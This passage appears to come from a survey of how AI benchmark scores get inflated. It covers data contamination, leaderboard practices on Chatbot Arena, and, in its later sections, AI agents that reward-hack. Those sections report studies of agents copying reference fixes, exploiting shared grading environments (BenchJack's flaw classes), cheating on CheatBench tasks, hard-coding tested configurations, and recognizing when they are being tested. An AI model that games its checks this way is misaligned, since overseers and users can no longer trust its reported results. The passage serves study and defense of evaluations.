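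They then trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the copies were exact or reworded, so comparing the seen items with fresh ones did not reveal the contamination. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen items and 9 on the unseen ones, so about half of the gain on the seen items was a sample gap. Reworded copies raised accuracy by 2 points on the seen items and 7 on the unseen ones.

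Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow because scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. However, the comparisons are weak. For MuSR, Olmo 3 scores only slightly better than chance on the related benchmark, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied "training on the test task", which does not require leaked test items. It includes adding question-and-answer data to a model's general training text, or choosing that text by its effect on benchmark scores. They do not regard this as cheating. Developers can do it while screening test items out of the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, checks 1,535 training tasks for overlap with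 3,251 test items.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They fitted the formula

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in the model's original training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead for the same amount of computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

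They then trained every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also tried to recreate the lead by giving the practice to copies of the older models. These copies then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the models without it. The difference disappeared again when both groups received further practice.

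A change of format showed that the newer models led on MMLU mostly because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions. In a "cloze" test, the model sees the question without lettered options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models' 7-point lead on MMLU shrank to less than a point in this format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, they had no significant lead until the researchers converted the questions to multiple choice. They then led by 12 and 11 points, respectively. Because the lead depended on the format, memorization of the questions is unlikely to explain it.

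Other evidence suggests that knowing a fact and picking it from a list are separate skills. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a language model through its training and found that it became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 steps, but at answering multiple-choice questions only after 99,000.

Keeping a test secret or making a new one does not solve the problem. Newer models also led older ones by about 1.5 points on GPQA, whose makers restrict access to the questions, and on MuSR, which was new at the time. When all models were given the same practice, these leads were 0.2 points or less. On MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, practice removed only part of the lead, perhaps because the practice material was less similar to those tests. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that even a recently published test may be contaminated.

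The conclusion assumes that the models received enough extra training to make their earlier practice irrelevant. Some had already trained on similar tasks, so giving every model the same extra material might not have fully removed their advantage. The lead disappeared after this training, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

It also doesn't show that the newer models had learned only test technique. Practice can supply what gave them their lead, but practice on 600,000 math problems may well teach an older model mathematics. For MMLU, the cloze test suggests that the lead was mostly skill at multiple choice, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have no similar comparison for GSM8K.

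Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general method. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after training each model on the benchmark's training set. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a given pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time before this training and about 88 percent of the time after it.

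The new rankings measure a model's potential, or how well it can perform after further training. They are useful to a company that plans to train a model for its own work, but a customer who will use the model as it is needs to know its current performance. The method also requires training data, which many benchmarks lack, and permission to train the model, which some commercial developers do not readily give. The study included no models with more than 14 billion parameters.

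### When practice is real learning

Defenders of practice can reply that people often learn this way. A medical student who works through old exam questions learns some medicine. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practice for a benchmark to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies at 2,340 meters. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organizers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

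Knowing about a test in advance does not make an improvement fake. But whether practice counts as learning depends on what the benchmark's users want, so someone has to measure that separately.

A controlled comparison would train one copy of a model on the practice material and another on the same amount of unrelated text, because any extra training might help. Researchers would then compare the copies on fresh test items and on work that users care about. That work would have a different format from the test and a better judge than the test's grader. If the practiced copy does 10 points better on the test, a gain of 8 points on the users' work would mean that most of the improvement is real learning, while no gain there would mean that the practice produced causal Goodhart.

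If the model fixes bugs, maintainers could review patches from both copies without knowing which copy wrote them. For GSM8K, the comparison could use calculations from real invoices or recipes, with irrelevant details left in. Asking MMLU questions without lettered options is an easy first step, but it tests only whether the gain depends on the format.

The comparison tasks have to be related to the practice without copying it. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience with business tasks, explains that an agent may improve by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the procedure that the test requires. If the training tasks have nothing in common with the test, a lack of improvement doesn't measure the agent's ability to learn. GDPevo therefore spreads rules across five training tasks and combines them differently in five test tasks. A similar design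 for word problems could show how much of the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K came from better mathematical ability.

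## Developers who compete for leaderboard rank

When customers and investors follow a public ranking, a developer gains from a high rank whether or not its model is better. This gives developers a reason to exploit the benchmark, though a developer can also practice for it without meaning to mislead anyone. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent exploits the proxy. On a leaderboard that agent is usually the developer, although an AI model can also exploit its grader without anyone wanting it to.

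### Misaligned agents and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two cases. In both, a "regulator" relies on a metric, just as a customer relies on scores to choose a model.

In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal and acts in the knowledge that the regulator will select by the metric. Suppose a company wants customers to choose chatbots that are cheap for it to run, and flattery inflates the score that customers go by. At first, flattering chatbots are no cheaper than plain ones. The company then withdraws the chatbots that are flattering and expensive, along with those that are plain and cheap. Among the rest, flattery and cheapness go together, so customers who pick the highest score tend to pick a cheap chatbot without knowing it. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

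M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X

Here M_R is the customers' metric, G_R is the quality they want, and X is the error in the metric, in this case flattery. G_A is the company's goal, and M_A is what the company selects for. If X and G_A are measured from their averages, their product is high when both are above average or both are below.

In a cobra effect, the regulator gives the agent a new goal by rewarding the metric. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In a "normal" cobra effect, the agent changes something the regulator overlooked that affects the metric, as when a developer trains a chatbot to use the formatting that voters like. In a "non-causal" one, the agent only selects more aggressively among existing options, as when a developer tests many finished chatbots and publishes the best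 score.

A common objection is that the adversarial category names an actor, whereas the other three name statistical mechanisms. An adversary has to use one of those mechanisms, by selecting for noise, pushing the score into a region where the old relation fails, or intervening on something that raises only the score. Manheim and Garrabrant accept this, since they describe agents as working through the earlier kinds. The category is also very broad, covering both fraud and competition within the rules.

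The objection is right about how far to discount a score, because the same error needs the same correction whatever the developer intended. The label is more useful for predicting what happens after people learn to correct for the error, because a competitor may look for another way to gain, while random noise stays the same. For example, if a leaderboard starts to penalize long answers, developers may turn to headings and bold type.

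### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023, is a good test because its scores come from human votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of these "battles" into scores. Leaving out ties, the probability that model A beats model B is

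P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their scores. A 100-point lead means that A wins 64 percent of the votes, and a 17-point lead means that it wins about 52 percent.

Visitors keep writing new prompts, so models have no fixed set of items to memorize. The sample gap is the difference between a model's published score and the score it would get from an unlimited number of new votes. The proxy gap is the difference between pleasing these voters and being useful to the people who consult the ranking.

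The ranking can go wrong even if nobody exploits it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in English fell from over 80 percent to nearly 50 percent between April 2023 and January 2025. A retired model keeps the score it earned on the old mix of prompts. By the paper's count, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

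### Publishing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues also studied private testing. The site let companies test unreleased models under code names and choose which one to release with a public score. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the site. They collected about 5,900 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested before it released Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker.

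LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the site's policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. That answers the charge of secrecy but doesn't establish how much a company gains by publishing its best result.

If the variants are identical, the winner's higher score is due entirely to chance. After n votes, a score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that the best of 50 identical variants would gain 17.7 points, but they multiplied the standard error by an upper limit, √(2 ln 50). The exact multiplier for 50 candidates is 2.25, which gives about 14 points, close to the roughly 11 points LMArena got from its own simulation.

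The researchers and the operators mainly disagree about variants that differ. In the researchers' main simulation, the best of 20 different variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission, although their summary of findings gives about 100 points for only ten variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers let the variants differ. This is a fair criticism of the size of the estimate, since nobody outside the companies knows how much real variants differ.

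A larger difficulty is that most of this gain is not luck. The table shows the expected results for the best of 50 variants, each with 3,000 votes, relative to the average variant. In the second row, the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues.

| Variants | Winner's published lead | Lead after unlimited fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
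| Identical | 14 points | 0 points |
| Different | 47 points | 43 points |

Singh and colleagues call the whole lead selection bias and point out that more votes do not remove it. But the 43 points that remain in the second row reflect a real difference in how often voters prefer the winner. LMArena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, and a customer who shares the voters' tastes gets a better model. The score is more misleading as a comparison between companies, because an equally capable rival that tested only one variant would score about 43 points lower on average.

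The lasting lead can still overstate how well the model serves customers. If half of the variance in the variants' true scores comes from a style that voters like but customers do not need, about half of the 43 points comes from that style. This is also regressional Goodhart, but new votes from similar people will repeat the error because it comes from the voters' judgment.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, the 17-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. But a company that published the higher of two such scores would still gain about 6 points on average from luck alone.

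Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. This difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably not all luck. One pair is too little evidence to estimate how much versions usually differ.

After the dispute, LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until new votes came in. By April 2026, the site had changed its name to Arena, and its rules required this label for every model that a company had tested anonymously before release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants. The provisional-score rule corrects for the luck in the winner's score, which accounts for about 4 of the 47 points in the second row of the table.

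### Training on voters' prompts

Private testing also gives companies data, because a company that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34 percent of the battles in their sample. The highest figure for the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI was 3.4 percent. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for visitors.

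To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, where an AI judge compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

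| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation comes from models without this training, which can weaken it. For instance, the AI judge might rate some habit in the Arena data higher than human voters do.

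The researchers describe the result as overfitting to the Arena, but the improvement appeared on a separate set of prompts from the same site, which suggests the other of the two gaps. The improvement came from training, and it would be causal Goodhart if the model became no more useful to the people who rely on the ranking. The flat MMLU scores don't show that the model became no more useful, since a model can get better at explaining, writing or following instructions without knowing more facts. A better check would compare the three copies on open-ended requests from people who don't use the Arena.

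New votes would not remove an advantage that carries over to new prompts. They might not even remove the benefit of memorized answers, because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### Llama 4 and the voters' tastes

A company can also tune a model to what voters like. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, but it had entered a different version on the Arena. Meta's launch announcement attributed the entry's score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". The site's operators said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

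The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the site tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AI News reports that Meta described the experimental version as optimized for chat and said it "also performs well on LM Arena".

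One problem was that readers could mistake one model's score for another's. Neither gap describes this error, because both concern a single model. Votes on the downloadable version corrected the error. Arena now also requires a company that shows a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one shown. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

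The tuning is a separate problem, and more votes on the experimental version would not have corrected it, because new visitors would probably have liked the same style. That style may be part of the goal for someone who wants a pleasant conversation, but for someone who wants correct and concise answers, the tuning is causal Goodhart because it is an intervention that exploits voters' tastes. It can also be extremal Goodhart if answers become much longer than the ones for which voters' preference for detail was a good guide to quality.

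The fall to 32nd place does not show how much of the higher score came from style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. To find out, researchers could rewrite the same answers in a plain style and an elaborate one, check that the content has not changed, and have voters compare them.

Attackers may also vote dishonestly. Singh and colleagues did not test this, but they cite studies in which attackers recognized a model by its answers and voted for it. Voting this way comes close to setting the metric directly. More honest votes would dilute the false ones, unless the attackers kept voting too.

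### Do models do better on publicized benchmarks?

Chatbot Arena may be unusual, because few benchmarks offer companies so much private feedback. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind-funded study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, looked for gaming across many benchmarks. If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they publicize, or report only their best results, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others.

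To compare models that had taken different tests, the researchers fitted the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it.

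They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from 9 optimized-for benchmarks and once from 10 others. All 19 dated from 2024 or later, which kept the two groups similar in difficulty. To put the two estimates on a common scale, the researchers included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and they repeated the analysis with different anchors.

On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks. That equals between two and three months of progress for the leading models, which improved by about 0.55 units a year. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers also split the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each anchor. The share of random splits that produced a difference at least as large (the p-value) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the effect was not statistically significant.

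This is some evidence against very large and general gaming, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the differences from random splits are roughly normal, the observed difference would need to be about 1.5 to 2 times as large to be significant.

The test could also miss gaming for reasons that more benchmarks would not fix:

- One report by one developer puts a benchmark in the optimized-for group for every model, including models whose makers ignored it. A developer can also tune for a benchmark without publishing a score.
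- The restriction to recent benchmarks leaves out GSM8K and MMLU, where other researchers found large effects of practice.
- Ho and colleagues avoided collecting data on systems that somebody had heavily optimized for one benchmark, such as the many specialized agents for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for measuring general capability, but it removes likely cases of gaming.
- Practice on a common format can raise scores in both groups, and the comparison then shows no difference.

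Even a significant result would not have proved gaming, because developers may publicize the benchmarks closest to their customers' work, and a model that is better at that work should score higher on them. In the same data, Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than it predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code than for images, which could be a sensible product decision.

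### How many datasets it takes to rig a ranking

A benchmark's design affects how easy it is to game, even if gaming is rare. Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of datasets, and a developer might reach the top by training on only some of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem in social choice theory, the study of voting rules. Each dataset is treated as a voter that ranks the models, and training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to rank one model higher.

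If a model gets a perfect score on every dataset it trains on and its other scores stay the same, the best strategy for a leaderboard that averages scores is to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement. Suppose the leader averages 80 over ten datasets and the developer's model averages 70, so the model needs 100 more points to catch up. If its two lowest scores are 40 and 50, perfect scores on those datasets add 110 points, which puts it in the lead.

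A leaderboard can instead rank models by mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. Raising a score from 40 to 100 on one dataset then helps only to the extent that the model overtakes rivals. If the dataset is hard for everyone and a score of 40 already beats most rivals, the developer gains little.

The researchers applied four ranking rules to two real leaderboards, one with 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and one with 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. For each model, they calculated how many datasets it would need to train on to reach first place. The table gives the median across models. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the datasets.

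| Rule | MMLU subjects | BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

These medians describe a typical model, but a close rival of the leader may need far fewer datasets. With at most five MMLU subjects, 14 percent of the models could reach first place under the average score and 5 percent under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figure was about 1 percent or less under every rule.

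Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under the mean win rate when no two models tie on a dataset, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because the researchers found exact answers for both leaderboards with standard software.

The assumptions favor the developer, since in practice training on leaked items may raise scores only partly and may lower them on other tasks. But the count may overstate the protection, because someone who has the test items for 12 tasks may well have them for all 24, and adding the rest to the training data might take little extra work. The mean win rate also depends on which models are on the leaderboard, so a developer might improve its position by entering extra models instead of training on more datasets.

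## AI models that pass the grader without doing the task

An AI agent can game a test while taking it, whereas a developer games a leaderboard before a test or between tests. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools to open files and run commands, then looking at the results to decide what to do next. A benchmark has to give the agent a computer environment to work in, and that environment often contains parts of the test. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score or reward without doing the intended task.

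### Why more tasks do not help

In a bug-fixing task, the agent edits the same code that the unit tests run on, so it can cheat in several ways. It may find the correct fix somewhere in the environment and copy it. It may alter something the tests depend on so that they pass whatever the code does. Or it may write code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and does nothing else.

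*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, which had an announced score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the projects' stored history. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination", because the agent uses information it would not have in the realistic setting. The copying happens during the test, so it can inflate the score of a model that never saw the benchmark in training.

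Suppose an agent can fix 40 percent of the bugs in a benchmark, and a flaw in the grading program would let it pass any task. It uses the flaw on half of the tasks it can't fix, so it scores 70 percent. It will again average 70 percent on new tasks with the same grader. All 30 points of error are therefore in the proxy gap, and a longer test would not reduce them.

Unlike adding tasks, adding tests to each task changes the grader. Hidden tests can catch an agent that hard-codes the answers to the visible ones, but they may add little to other checks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. An AI judge that reviewed the agents' work was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

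### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find out how much such flaws could raise a score. The program directs an AI coding agent through an audit. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches the code for flaws, and builds an exploit designed to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit has to run the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model being tested.

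To guide the search, they sorted past cases of reward hacking into eight classes of flaw:

- Poor isolation: the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading.
- Reachable answers: the agent can open the reference solutions, either in its own files or online.
- Unsafe execution: the grader runs text that the agent wrote as if it were part of the grading program.
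- Manipulable AI judges: a judge model can mistake part of the agent's answer for instructions.
- Weak text matching: the scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right words.
- Gaps in the scoring logic: the scorer checks an easier condition than the intended one.
- Misplaced trust: the grader accepts a result that the agent could have altered.
- Excessive permissions: the agent has access rights that its task does not require.

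The audit covered ten agent benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, web browsing and using desktop programs, and reported 219 flaws. On nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the exploits reached near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, which combines quite different tasks, the exploit worked mainly on one group of them and the score stayed below 90 percent.

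The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how exploitable it is, because a single flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them. Poor isolation and misplaced trust were the most damaging, and each contributed to the exploits on four benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but another BenchJack run found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because small code changes can't fix a design in which the agent and the grader share an environment.

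Repeated patching worked better on the four benchmarks with sounder designs. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10 percent on all four and zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit. The patches respond only to BenchJack's attacks, so a different attacker might still succeed. A secure grader can still reward the wrong thing, as unit tests do when they pass a patch that a maintainer would reject.

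The audit measures what a determined attacker could do. BenchJack studied each grader's code before attacking, whereas a model being tested has to find a flaw while working on the task, unless it already has information about the flaw. If the strongest models had routinely used these exploits, the top scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 would have been close to 100 percent instead of 79.2 percent.

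### How often models cheat

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models cheat when they get the chance. Most of its environments combine a task that calls for honest work, a planted clue that leads to a way of cheating, and a defined action that counts as cheating. In one, the agent competes to work out where a photograph was taken from what is visible in it, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the reference coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to open the file counts as cheating.

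The overall rate is an average over ten categories. Nine count cheating attempts, and the tenth measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates toward the user's views. Across nine agents, the overall rate ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Rates also differed widely between categories. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 percent of the mathematical research episodes, which accounts for more than half of its overall rate, and never cheated in five other categories. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had an overall rate of 71.9 percent but didn't cheat on any software engineering task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on 68 percent of them.

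These rates mostly measure what agents do after honest work has failed, because honest work cannot succeed in several environments. The photograph checker compares answers with random coordinates, and the creative writing checker accepts only text that nearly matches a hidden reference. An agent that would do a solvable task honestly might look for another way to pass after several rejections. The definition of cheating is also strict. In many environments, reading the first lines of an answer file counts as cheating even if the agent never uses them.

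The wording of the task matters a great deal. Phan and colleagues added a short reminder to the instructions, either to do one's own work or not to cheat:

| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| To do one's own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| Not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

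In a separate chess test, the original instructions asked agents to show they could beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence to ask about playing "with other players". Over 20 games per condition, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 percent to zero.

In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan published much lower rates for some of the newest models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's results on 25 scenarios. The table compares these results with the CheatBench rates.

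| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

The three models that took both tests had rates 7 to 27 points lower on Gray Swan's, so the tests themselves differ. This could be because Gray Swan's scenarios state their rules more plainly or can more often be completed honestly. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the rate. When Phan and colleagues replaced Muse Spark 1.3's own software with a general-purpose alternative, the model's average rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent.

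The much larger differences for OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable involve new versions of the models, which may actually cheat less but may also be better at recognizing a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. In CheatBench, however, agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the episodes in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3 percent of the others. This comparison doesn't show whether suspicion makes agents cheat more or less, because an agent that has found the planted clue has more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat. Running GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same scenarios would at least separate the change in the model from the change in the test.

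Cheating rates vary between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates between 0 and 13.9 percent for 13 models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests took shortcuts or broke explicit rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so in about 14 percent of cases. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setup and cannot be applied directly to an ordinary benchmark.

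Cheating can raise a score only on the tasks where it happens, so an agent that cheats on 4 percent of a benchmark's tasks can gain at most 4 points. If models behaved on ordinary benchmarks as they did in Gray Swan's scenarios, cheating would inflate GPT-6.2 Astra's score by less than a point but could inflate Grok 4.7's by up to 51. Cheating is also a concern outside benchmarks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be "very close to 0%", because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and reward hacking was a contributing factor.

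More capable models have more opportunities to cheat. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies. On four CheatBench tasks, Phan and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and acted on fewer of the ones they found. But GPT-5 cheated in 95 percent of the creative writing episodes, compared with 35 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

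### Faster programs that failed on new settings

In CheatBench, researchers planted the opportunities to cheat. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, instead gave models the ordinary engineering job of speeding up GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics chip) and examined the code they produced. There were 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography.

Each task started with a working program, and one of three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) improved it over 10 to 15 rounds:

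1. The model proposed a new version.
2. Test software ran it on a few visible configurations, which are combinations of settings such as the size of the input or the type of arithmetic.
3. The new version replaced the old one only if its score was higher.
4. The model saw the speed and correctness on each configuration and tried again.

A program scored zero if any output was wrong. Otherwise, its score was the geometric mean of its speeds, each as a fraction of the hardware's limit. After the last round, the surviving program ran on a held-out configuration whose results the model had never seen. The instructions required programs to handle any settings, and nobody asked the models to exploit the test.

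Gallego counted a program as a win if it was at least 1.05 times as fast as the original on the visible configurations. Of 53 wins, 16 failed on the held-out configuration because they fell short of that speedup or gave wrong results. An audit sorted the failures by cause. The table gives one example of each cause, with speeds relative to the original program.

| Verdict | Failures | Example | Visible | Held-out |
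|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 11 | A fast path for the one tested setting | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Overfit | 3 | A method suited to evenly spread data | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign | 2 | A real improvement that reached a hardware limit | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the gamed example, Opus 4.7 was speeding up a step in a cryptographic proof. The parameter d was 2 in every visible configuration and 3 in the held-out one. The model wrote special code for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower code for every other value. Two other gamed programs gave wrong results on the held-out configuration.

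In the overfit example, Gemini had to add points on a curve into numbered buckets. Its method worked well when the points were spread evenly, but in the held-out data one bucket received about 38 percent of the points. The program did not check which test it was running. In the benign example, Gemini's program was better, but the held-out input was so large that memory speed limited the old and new versions equally.

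An AI model did the grading, and Gallego reviewed it. A second AI grader, working without the first one's verdicts, classified the 16 failures as 9 gamed, 3 overfit and 4 benign. The failure rate is also uncertain because there were only 53 wins. Even if the results were independent, its 95 percent interval would run from about 20 to 44 percent. All the results come from one type of chip, with one run of each model on each task.

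Gallego's "gamed" and "overfit" do not correspond to the proxy gap and the sample gap. One gamed program had special code for grids 256, 1,024 and 2,048 cells wide, the widths in the visible tests. Its advantage disappears at other widths, so it belongs to the sample gap and fits the definition of overfitting used here. The program for d = 2 can't be classified until the benchmark's makers specify what the visible configurations are a sample of. If the source of test items contains only configurations with d = 2, the speedup will hold on any number of fresh items, and the failure belongs to the proxy gap. It belongs to the sample gap if the source includes other values of d.

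### Hiding the held-out setting

The instructions for three of the cryptographic tasks mistakenly disclosed the held-out setting. Four winning programs contained special code for that setting and passed the final check. They count among the 37 successes, so the 16 failures understate how often models wrote code for particular tests.

To test whether the disclosure caused this, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original instructions and once with the held-out setting removed from them. Four of the nine final programs contained special code for the setting when it was disclosed. The same four model and task combinations produced no such code when it was removed. In that second condition, one other program included the hidden setting among several that GPT-5.5 had apparently guessed from a public standard, but the program was fast on all of them.

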